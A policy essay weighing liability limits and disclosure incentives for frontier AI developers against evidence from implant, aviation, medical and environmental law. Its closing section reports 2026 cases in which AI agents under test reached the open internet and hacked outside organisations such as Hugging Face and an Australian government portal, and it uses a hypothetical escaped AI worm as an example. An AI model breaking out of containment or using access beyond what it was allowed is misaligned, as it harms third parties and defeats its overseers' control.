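There is some evidence that courts are biased against new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Viscusi and Michael Moore also found that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to their sales. Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike new technology, but it could also mean that new products hurt more people before their makers learn how to make them safe.

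Lawsuits can cost a company so much that it stops selling a product, even when it wins them. Viscusi gives the example of G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in a single year successfully defending four lawsuits over a contraceptive device. The device had annual sales of only $11 million, and Searle discontinued it.

### Research spending and patents

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that most manufacturers did more research when their liability costs were higher, which is evidence against the claim that liability generally discourages innovation. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, those costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs and turned negative only at very high ones. It was also stronger for research into products than into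 manufacturing processes, perhaps because companies were looking for designs that would attract fewer lawsuits.

The study compared large American companies with one another using data from the mid-1980s, so the causation could run the other way. A company that invents more may sell riskier products and pay more for liability insurance. Viscusi concedes that causality is difficult to sort out.

It is hard to say whether a frontier developer would be past the turning point, where liability stops encouraging research and starts to discourage it. If its liability costs so far are small relative to its revenue, it is in the range where liability encourages research. But if an insurer tried to charge for the risk of a catastrophe, the premium might push the developer past the turning point.

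In a 2016 study, Galasso and Luo examined how reducing liability affects innovation by comparing medical instrument patents across American states from 1985 to 2005, as some states capped damages for pain and suffering. Patenting fell by about 14 per cent where caps applied. Doctors who worry about lawsuits buy devices that make a bad outcome less likely, and caps apparently weakened that demand. The drop was largest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical instruments showed no effect, so a general slump in invention is an unlikely explanation. The most valuable patents were also unaffected, so the loss of innovation was smaller than the 14 per cent fall suggests.

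That study mainly concerns protection for doctors, who use the devices, whereas SB 3444 would have protected only developers. The developers' customers would still have wanted safe models, so the result is weaker evidence against that bill than against a proposal to protect businesses that use AI.

Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits against the makers themselves, using data on 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same product category. Other companies in that category were also less likely to apply, though the drop was smaller. This supports the third premise. Companies may hold back partly because plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective.

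The damage was narrow, though. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, neighbouring product categories didn't suffer, and the companies patented as much as before. A frontier developer might suffer more, because it sells one general-purpose technology rather than dozens of separate devices, and seven years is a very long time in its industry.

### The implant makers that lost their suppliers

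The strongest evidence that liability discourages innovation comes from another part of the device industry. In the 1980s DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, which used five cents' worth in each implant. The implants began to break up inside patients, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which still had money. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that patients filed 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it over $40 million, while its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars.

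DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants after being sued, and several other large suppliers did the same after similar suits over silicone breast implants. In one industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they named fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with other medical device patents from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the rest. The decline affected valuable inventions as well as trivial ones. American companies cut back much more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. A general loss of faith in implants therefore doesn't explain the drop. The suppliers' own polymer research continued as before, because implants were a negligible part of their sales.

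Galasso and Luo also estimate that, for four common types of implant, the missing devices cost society $11.9 billion a year. Patients, doctors and hospitals would have received $10.6 billion of that and the manufacturers only $1.2 billion. These figures are illustrative. The total falls to $4.1 billion if fewer hospitals are assumed to have adopted the devices, and neither total fully counts the injuries that may have been avoided because there were fewer new implants. Even so, a manufacturer that receives a tenth of the benefit will abandon many projects that would be worthwhile for society.

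In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, as long as their material wasn't defective. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs.

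If the Act caused this recovery, patients gave up little for it. The claims they lost were of a kind that DuPont had been defeating anyway, and they could still sue the company that made the implant, whereas SB 3444 would have protected the AI developer itself.

### Light aircraft after 1994

Supporters of limits often cite the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which protects manufacturers of small aircraft from lawsuits over accidents in planes more than 18 years old. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) explains that before the Act, manufacturers had a "long liability tail" of machines 40 or more years old. Cessna had stopped making piston aircraft, and Piper had gone bankrupt.

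American manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978, 928 in 1994 and 2,816 in 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. The article covers a study for Congress, the General Accounting Office's *General Aviation* (2001), which rated the Act the most significant contributor to the recovery but also credited a strong economy and the popularity of shared ownership.

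The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the manufacturers' own association had told Congress that research and development investment had risen by 150 per cent since the Act. Cessna restarted its production lines, and Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA* notes that Cirrus and Lancair, which didn't make production aircraft in the early 1990s, entered the market.

This is weaker evidence than the implant study because it compares the industry only with its own past. Shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, so either liability for old planes wasn't the whole problem or the Act removed too little of that liability.

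The Act's supporters also cite its effect on accidents. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok studied accidents as planes passed the age of 18, when the manufacturer's liability ended. In a later version quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), they estimate that this change reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 per cent, largely because owners and pilots flew somewhat less and changed how they flew.

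Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) explains that the study isolates the behavior of the people who used the planes, because the planes already existed. The study therefore doesn't show that limits make manufacturers' products safer. Pilots can fly more carefully once they know that nobody will compensate them, but a stranger whose city suffers an AI-assisted attack can't reduce the risk in this way.

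Manufacturers also stayed fully liable for every new plane during its first 18 years, so the Act reduced their liability for older planes while leaving them an incentive to design new ones carefully.

### More research or safer research

A rise in patents or product launches is weak evidence that the new products are safer. Liability can reduce the number of new products and still improve them. In the 2024 study, devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, and companies filed more safety-related patents. Galasso and Luo also cite their earlier finding that press coverage of CT scanner accidents led the whole industry to invent more, especially ways to reduce radiation risk.

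Supporters of limits reply that new products are often safer than the old ones they replace. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) gives an example from aviation. Companies had built few replacement aircraft since 1985, and pilots kept flying an ageing fleet when new technology could have produced safer planes. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that compares states that adopted tort reforms with states that did not. It associates several reforms, including damage caps, with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding road accidents. This is only an association across whole states, and it fits poorly with Zabinski and Black's finding that hospital injuries rose after states adopted caps.

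The catastrophic risks that SB 3444 covered grow with the capability of AI models, even though newer models may be safer in some ways, for instance if they refuse more dangerous requests. Old planes are more dangerous than new ones because they wear out, but an old model is usually less able than a new one to help a terrorist. For these risks, the aviation argument seems to apply to safety tools but hardly at all to models. A developer with immunity for negligence might release more models and spend less on containing them.

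### Signs of a chill in frontier AI

None of these studies examined AI companies, so the argument that limits would encourage innovation in frontier AI rests on analogy. The visible signs don't suggest that liability has deterred investors. OpenAI's valuation rose steeply in 2025 and 2026 while ordinary liability law applied to it, and developers kept releasing new models throughout.

These facts can't rule out that liability has held back some investment or some models. Investment might have grown even faster with a limit, or investors may have assumed that Congress would eventually grant one. Outsiders also don't learn that a model was withheld unless the developer announces it. Even then the reason matters, because liability is meant to deter companies from releasing models that are too dangerous.

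By a rough calculation, the burden of liability is small unless the danger is large. The $20 billion accident in the earlier examples has an expected cost of $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue, so removing that cost entirely would hardly change what such a company builds. A 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion accident has an expected cost of $10 billion, or about 15 per cent of revenue. Full liability might then discourage some releases, but society would have good reason to want some of them discouraged. Fear of unpredictable verdicts could make the burden heavier than these expected costs.

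The implant case points to a more realistic danger, that suppliers will withdraw. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this might happen, because it combines large suppliers, small start-ups and harms that are hard to predict. Suppose a start-up builds a medical assistant on a frontier developer's model, the assistant injures patients, and the start-up goes bankrupt. The patients would probably sue the developer, which might then refuse to serve medical start-ups. Unlike DuPont, the developer depends on this technology for its income and can't abandon it, but it could easily drop one risky group of customers.

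SB 3444 would have done little about this, because the patients would be suing over ordinary injuries. A rule like the 1998 Act would fit the problem better.

### Small developers and open-weight models

Some costs of liability burden small companies more than large ones. A lawsuit that costs $5 million to defend could bankrupt a start-up but would have little effect on Alphabet. In the implant industry, patenting fell less at the six largest patent holders than at other companies. The six could afford to give suppliers insurance and contractual protection.

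Most start-ups would be judgment-proof against catastrophic damages, meaning that they would have too few assets to pay them. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) worry that liability makes firms that sell AI legal advice too cautious, and also that these firms have too little money to care about the full harm they might do. Both can be true of the same firm, because it has to pay defence costs from the first lawsuit but cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

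Their example shows why small AI services can be valuable. An airline owes a passenger $50 for a cancelled flight. A lawyer would cost $500, so the passenger gives up, but an AI adviser that charges $10 would make the claim worth pursuing. The example does not measure how many such services liability has prevented.

Helping small developers is a weak argument for the Illinois bill, because a start-up below the bill's computing threshold would have stayed under ordinary liability law while its largest competitors gained immunity.

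The argument from uncaptured benefits fits open-weight models better. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, alter and run the model. Researchers and small businesses gain a great deal, but the developer may earn nothing from them, so it has little income to offset even a modest expected liability. It also can't withdraw the model once it is published. Like the aircraft manufacturers before 1994, it could face claims decades after release.

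The same features make the harm harder to control. Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't monitor misuse or correct a flaw in copies that other people hold. Almost all the care it can take comes before publication, so the incentive to test at that stage is unusually important. A time limit on claims, as in the aviation law, would shorten the developer's exposure to claims without removing that incentive. The limit would need to be long enough for a serious misuse to come to light, but nobody knows how long that would take.

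### Competition with China

Supporters of lighter rules also argue that the United States must not slow its own developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, on "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". He was praising a White House proposal for a national AI standard. His association estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption would raise tax revenue. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the value of a liability limit.

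Other industries offer some support for the worry. American implant companies lost ground to foreign ones in the 1990s. According to Viscusi, the National Academy of Sciences found in 1990 that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in new contraceptives, partly because of liability costs.

The argument depends on liability slowing American developers enough to matter, which it wouldn't do at a cost of 0.3 per cent of revenue. It also depends on Chinese developers escaping the same burden. A Chinese company whose model injures people in Illinois can be sued there, at least in principle, but victims would struggle to collect from a company with no American assets. This puts American developers at a real disadvantage, but a limit would remove it by leaving victims of American models as badly off as victims of Chinese ones.

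A lead in AI might still be valuable enough to justify some extra risk. But a catastrophe caused by a careless American developer could also end the country's lead, for example by turning the public against the technology. So someone who cares mainly about staying ahead has a reason to want developers to be careful.

### Buying the innovation another way

If society wants the drug-design model, it can subsidize the developer without reducing victims' claims. A subsidy of $30 million a year would turn the developer's $20 million loss into a $10 million profit. The developer would still pay for all the harm it caused, so it would keep its full incentive to take care, which the cap would halve.

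Supporters of limits can answer that subsidies require taxes and officials who know which products deserve a subsidy. A limit costs the treasury nothing and automatically helps every product, including those no official has thought of. The objection about officials' knowledge is a good one, because officials who couldn't tell the two models apart might well subsidise the marketing model too.

But the people who get hurt pay for a limit, and it gives the most help to developers of the most dangerous products. A limit that halves expected payments saves $50 million a year for the developer of a model that does $100 million of harm, but only $500,000 for the developer of an equally useful model that does $1 million.

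Insurance makes liability costs more predictable by replacing an uncertain judgment with a regular premium, and Amir and colleagues recommend it for AI legal services. But it can't solve the problem that developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. The premium for the drug-design model would have to cover the $100 million of expected harm plus the insurer's costs, so the model would still lose money under strict liability.

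Clearer standards of care would help more under negligence law, because a developer that knew what courts required could meet the standard and expect to owe nothing. But Galasso and Luo note that the American road safety regulator needed over a decade to establish such standards for conventional cars. And the implant suppliers left even though the law already favored them, because DuPont needed ten years to prove that it did.

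The 1998 Act let suppliers ask a court to dismiss a case early. Galasso and Luo report that suppliers invoked the Act in five cases over its first 18 years and won all of them. Early dismissal could similarly protect a chip maker or cloud provider from suits over a model it had no part in training, because a judge can quickly determine whether it was involved. Early dismissal would protect the developer less, because to decide whether a developer was careless, a court usually needs internal documents that victims can obtain only by suing.

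## The argument that limits encourage disclosure

Victims can obtain a developer's internal documents by suing, and a developer that expects this may write fewer of them. Supporters of liability limits infer that companies would be more open about dangers if they had less to fear from victims' lawsuits. SB 3444 applied this idea by requiring developers to publish two safety documents to receive immunity. The problem behind the argument is real, but the law can solve much of it without protecting careless conduct.

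### How lawsuits discourage written records

In the worm case, suppose an engineer had tested the containment a month before the accident and reported a hole in it. The report would be strong evidence for the victims because it would show that the company knew of the danger, which helps to prove negligence and might prove recklessness. Reports of earlier escapes would also help the victims, because the company could no longer call this one a surprise. And if the company had publicly promised to run such tests only on isolated computers, the jury would hear that it broke the promise.

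A lawyer who wants to keep the company's payments low will therefore advise it to promise little and to be careful about what it puts in writing. This advice can save the company money even when a written record would help prevent accidents. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and victims would have a 40 per cent chance of winning in court. The developer expects to pay $40 million a year. A written test report would help its engineers fix some faults and lower the chance of an accident to 0.8 per cent, but would also raise the victims' chance of winning to 60 per cent. The developer's expected payments would rise to $48 million a year, although the report would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year.

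| Rule | Expected payments without the report | Expected payments with the report | Effect of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $40 million | $48 million | Costs the developer $8 million |
| Privilege for the report | $40 million | $32 million | Saves the developer $8 million |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Makes no difference |

With a privilege, the court never sees the report, so the victims' chance of winning stays at 40 per cent and the developer gains from having fewer accidents. Immunity also removes the developer's reason for not writing the report, but a developer that owes no damages has less to gain from preventing accidents. If the testing cost $3 million, a developer with a privilege would still do it, while one with immunity would need some other motive, such as its reputation.

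The figures are invented. Records can also help a defendant, since a report of a fault that engineers promptly fixed is good evidence of care. Companies have most to fear from reports of faults they found but did not fix.

A case against the bank Capital One shows how the problem arises. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank. Its law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate, and the bank argued that Mandiant's report was confidential because it was written to prepare for lawsuits. In May 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing. The court thought Mandiant would have written much the same report without litigation. It also noted that the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant, which weakened the bank's claim that it was confidential.

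For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cybersecurity breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could see the findings, and that some lawyers had them write no final report. The interviews show that fear of lawsuits can stop a company from learning about its own failures, but they can't show how many later breaches this caused.

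### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also expose documents that a company would never publish. DuPont, the company that stopped supplying implant makers, is a well-documented example. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued it over cattle that were dying near one of its landfills. Nathaniel Rich recounts in *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016) that Tennant's lawyer, Robert Bilott, had to get a court order before DuPont gave him its files on PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The more than 110,000 pages he received showed that DuPont had studied the chemical's health effects for decades and knew that it had reached local drinking water.

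In 2001 Bilott sent the Environmental Protection Agency and other authorities a 972-page letter about what he had found. DuPont asked a court to stop him from passing on the information, and lost. Federal law already required companies to tell the agency about substantial risks from their chemicals. The agency alleged that DuPont had withheld such information for years, and in 2005 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting liability.

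The litigation also produced new knowledge. A settlement with local residents paid for a study of about 69,000 people, which a panel of scientists used to link PFOA to six diseases.

If DuPont had been immune from negligence claims, it could have asked the court to dismiss Tennant's case before handing over any files. An exception for recklessness might not have saved the case, because Tennant needed the files to find out what DuPont knew. Victims of an AI accident would face the same problem, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

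This process is slow and unreliable. DuPont's files became public long after its first studies of PFOA. Most cases settle, and courts often let the parties keep documents confidential. Someone also has to suspect the company before suing it, which is easier when the harm comes from a nearby landfill than from an AI model.

### Protecting the report, the reporter or the conduct

The law can respond to companies' fear of disclosure by protecting three different things.

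| What the law protects | Effect in the worm case | What victims keep |
|---|---|---|
| The report, through evidentiary privilege | The court doesn't see the engineer's report | Their claim, which they must prove with other evidence |
| The reporter | The regulator can't penalise the company or the engineer for a violation that they report | Their claim and, unless a privilege also applies, the right to use the report |
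| The conduct, through immunity | The company doesn't have to pay for careless containment | No claim for negligence |

The disclosure argument directly supports protecting reports and those who make them. A company may stay silent because a jury might read its report or because a regulator might fine it for what it admits. Keeping the report from the jury removes the first reason, and a promise from the regulator not to fine the company for its admissions removes the second.

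Encouraging disclosure justifies immunity only if a company stays silent mainly because it fears paying for the accident itself, and if immunity would bring out information that narrower protection would not. That information would also have to be worth more than the documents that lawsuits would have exposed and the care that liability would have encouraged.

Supporters of immunity can answer that a report may hurt a company even if no jury reads it. Once victims know that the containment had a flaw, they know whom to question and what other records to ask for. A privilege protects the report, but victims can still use other evidence to prove the facts in it. This is a serious limitation of privilege, and there is evidence for it in medicine.

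### Pilots and doctors

Aviation has the best-known system for protecting people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million.

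NASA removes names before it adds a report to its database. Under the FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation may still go on record. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another one in the previous five years.

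The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and it doesn't stop anyone from suing. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a developer that reported a contained escape during a test, but not one whose worm had already caused $5 billion in damage.

The number of reports suggests that pilots trust the system, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. Other improvements made flying safer over the same decades, and we can't observe American aviation without the system. The system also mainly protects individuals, whose fears may differ from those of a company deciding whether to publish.

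The University of Michigan's hospitals went further by admitting errors to the people who could sue over them. From the early 2000s, they investigated injuries, told patients when care had been at fault, apologised and offered compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims before and after the programme took full effect in 2003, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospitals' average spending on liability fell by about 59 per cent.

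The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later years, so the programme may account for only part of the improvement. Richard Boothman, who co-wrote the study, also ran the programme. Still, the hospitals admitted mistakes without any immunity and apparently were no worse off. They could afford to pay each patient they had injured, but a developer might not be able to pay all the claims from a catastrophe.

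By 2019, 39 states had tried to encourage such openness by passing apology laws, which keep a doctor's apology out of a malpractice trial. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested these laws with eight years of claims data from an insurer that covered 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who don't regularly operate, the laws increased the chance of being sued and the average payment, but they made no substantial difference among surgeons.

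An apology may tell a patient for the first time that someone made a mistake, and the patient can then look for other evidence. If this explains the result, the laws may have informed patients even though they failed to reduce lawsuits. The study can't confirm this because it measured claims, not how often doctors admitted errors. But doctors who see colleagues sued after apologising will learn to say less, so protecting only the report would not be enough to encourage them to disclose.

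Supporters of immunity could cite this as evidence that people will disclose what they did only if they are protected from liability for it. Michigan's experience suggests that an organisation can instead make disclosure worthwhile by compensating patients before they hire a lawyer.

### Companies that report their own violations

Environmental law provides evidence about companies. Under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that dates from 1995, a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and injured neighbours can still sue.

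Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, examined which facilities reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed also made reporting more likely. This is good evidence that protection encourages reporting, but the immunity protected the reporter only from the government's penalties and did not limit private claims.

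A company has a reason to confess when it expects to be found out anyway and to face a lighter penalty if it confesses. If nobody can punish or sue the company, an offer of leniency gives it no reason to confess. A liability limit that grants broad immunity could therefore weaken the threat of enforcement that protected reporting depends on.

Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) found a similar pattern among facilities that handle hazardous waste. Frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations, and those that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards. Stafford warned that some might disclose strategically to keep inspectors away. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) raised a related concern, finding that the violations companies disclosed tended to be minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often involved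 paperwork.

Toffel and Short were more positive in a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Facilities that reported their own violations went on to comply better with environmental rules, so regulators' trust in them seems to have been justified on average. But companies chose whether to take part, and those that did may already have been planning to improve.

Cybersecurity shows that legal protection alone may not lead companies to report much. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hacker's server, but not from claims that careless security allowed the attack. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) lists liability, privacy and antitrust protections among its benefits.

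The number of participants in the government's main automated channel for this information fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the amount of information they shared through it fell by 93 per cent, according to *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The inspector general attributed this partly to the loss of a major contributor and weak efforts to recruit others.

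Companies also share information through industry groups, so these figures don't measure all sharing. The decline happened while the legal protection stayed the same, which suggests that companies also need to find a system useful and trust the people who run it. Even so, a draft AI bill from June 2026 would keep the protection by extending the Act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

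### Senator Lummis's bill

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act, the most developed offer of immunity in exchange for disclosure. The bill, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, covers AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use in serving clients. It would therefore rarely apply to a catastrophe, but its disclosure conditions are much stricter than those of SB 3444.

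In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that professionals need to know what an AI system can and can't do before they rely on it, and that developers face legal risk even when professionals use their products responsibly. Under the bill, developers would publish this information about their systems, and professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give.

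To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before releasing its product and keep them up to date. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), defines the first, a model card, as a technical description of the training data sources, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The second, the model specification, contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden text that the product receives before a user types anything and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

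The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing at the time. In return, it would be immune from claims over the product's errors in professional use unless it had been reckless or committed wilful misconduct. The immunity would override state law, though victims could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

One part of the definition counts a false or incomplete answer as an "error" only if a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm. The immunity would therefore cover many of the mistakes for which developers are most likely to be liable in negligence.

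The updating rule has gaps too. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its medical model sometimes recommends dangerous doses for children. It has 30 days to update its documents. If a doctor follows the model's advice and a child is injured on 20 March, the developer keeps its immunity unless its silence was reckless. If the injury happens on 10 April and the developer hasn't updated its documents, the family can sue only if the missing update caused the injury, so they would have to show that the doctor would have read the update and acted on it. They could also sue the doctor, who might have had no way of knowing about the flaw.

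The 30 days start when the developer "discovers" a new failure. A developer that doesn't look for failures in its released products would have little to update, so the rule could discourage monitoring. A duty to investigate complaints from doctors would reduce this problem, but the bill doesn't include one.

The bill's approach makes more sense for professional tools than for catastrophic risks. A doctor who reads that a model is unreliable for children can stop using it for them, so disclosure prevents some injuries. But a stranger can't protect his computer from a worm by reading the developer's safety plan. Publishing the plan can help him only if a government, researcher or customer reads it and makes the developer change something.

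Congress has shown little interest in the exchange. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Lummis introduced it, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no later action. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, although it was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

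### Whether a published document contains information

Readers can learn something about a developer's safety from a document only if a careless developer would have had trouble publishing the same one. Suppose half of all developers test their models carefully. If every developer can qualify for protection by describing its testing programme, all of them will publish a description, and a reader will still think each developer has a 50 per cent chance of being careful.

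Now suppose developers must publish the result of an outside test that 80 per cent of careful developers would pass and only 20 per cent of careless ones. A pass would raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 80 per cent, and a failure would lower it to 20 per cent. The result is informative because the developer doesn't control it.

Immunity makes uninformative documents more likely, because careless developers have the most to gain from protection and will pay lawyers to write a plan that resembles everyone else's. Such a plan would have qualified under SB 3444, which required only summaries.

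The RISE Act does better on this point. A model specification includes instructions that the product actually receives, which are harder to invent than a description of good intentions. Outsiders can compare it with the product's behavior, and a developer that knowingly published a false one could still face a lawsuit. The model card is weaker because it must be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so developers could all publish less and still meet that standard.

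Even a vague plan can be of some use. Employees can point to it when they see the developer break it, and journalists can ask why the next version omits a safeguard. But a developer that expects this scrutiny will write a vaguer plan, for the same reasons that lawyers advise companies to write less.

### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

Between July and October 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had entered other organisations' computers during testing or training. The companies had no immunity and, in most cases, no clear legal duty to report. These cases are a limited test of whether companies will disclose dangerous failures without protection from lawsuits.

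| Company and organisation affected | When it happened | When the company learned of it | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform | 11 to 13 July at its height | Between 17 and 21 July | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic began notifying them on 27 July and told the public on 30 July |
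| Meta: one company | May | Late July | Meta told the public on 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Google confirmed it on 18 September |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, and the prime minister announced it on 24 September |

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began the review on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and contacted the three organisations three days after that. Neither of the two that it managed to reach had noticed anything, so they might never have known without Anthropic's report.

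OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach within four days of learning of it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, and soon discovered that its own models were responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI made the admission to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion.

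OpenAI later published information that could help a plaintiff and that a cautious lawyer would want to keep private. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI disclosed in its August technical report that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate.

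*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google during tests run by the security company Irregular were part of the same problem. Irregular told the developers in late July, and the public waited longest to hear from Google. Google disclosed its part only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

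Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so the other developers may have learned of the problem through its review. If so, one company's voluntary report to a shared supplier alerted its rivals, much as a pilot's report to NASA can warn another airline.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the government weeks after learning of the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him explaining that the company first "wanted to understand more of the facts". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

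Kwon didn't mention fear of lawsuits, though an executive making a public apology would have little reason to. OpenAI has since decided to notify organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had no new protection from liability when it did this, although the scandal had put it under heavy pressure.

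These cases are evidence against the claim that companies won't report serious failures without immunity, but liability may still have affected what the companies reported or when. Several disclosures followed outside pressure. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI came forward, Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Google was responding to a newspaper. Nobody can count the incidents that companies kept to themselves. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) quotes a September Axios report that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

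The security firm Manifold examined 59 public incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. The disclosures often left out what other companies would need to avoid the same failure. Only 24 per cent fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent identified the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median delay between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from concern about them. Its list goes back to July 2025 and covers more than the leading developers.

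Lawmakers could address both problems by protecting developers only when their reports are complete and prompt. They could, for example, promise not to fine a developer for an incident it reported within three days with a full account of the cause. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations", so the company apparently wanted guidance about reporting as well as protection.

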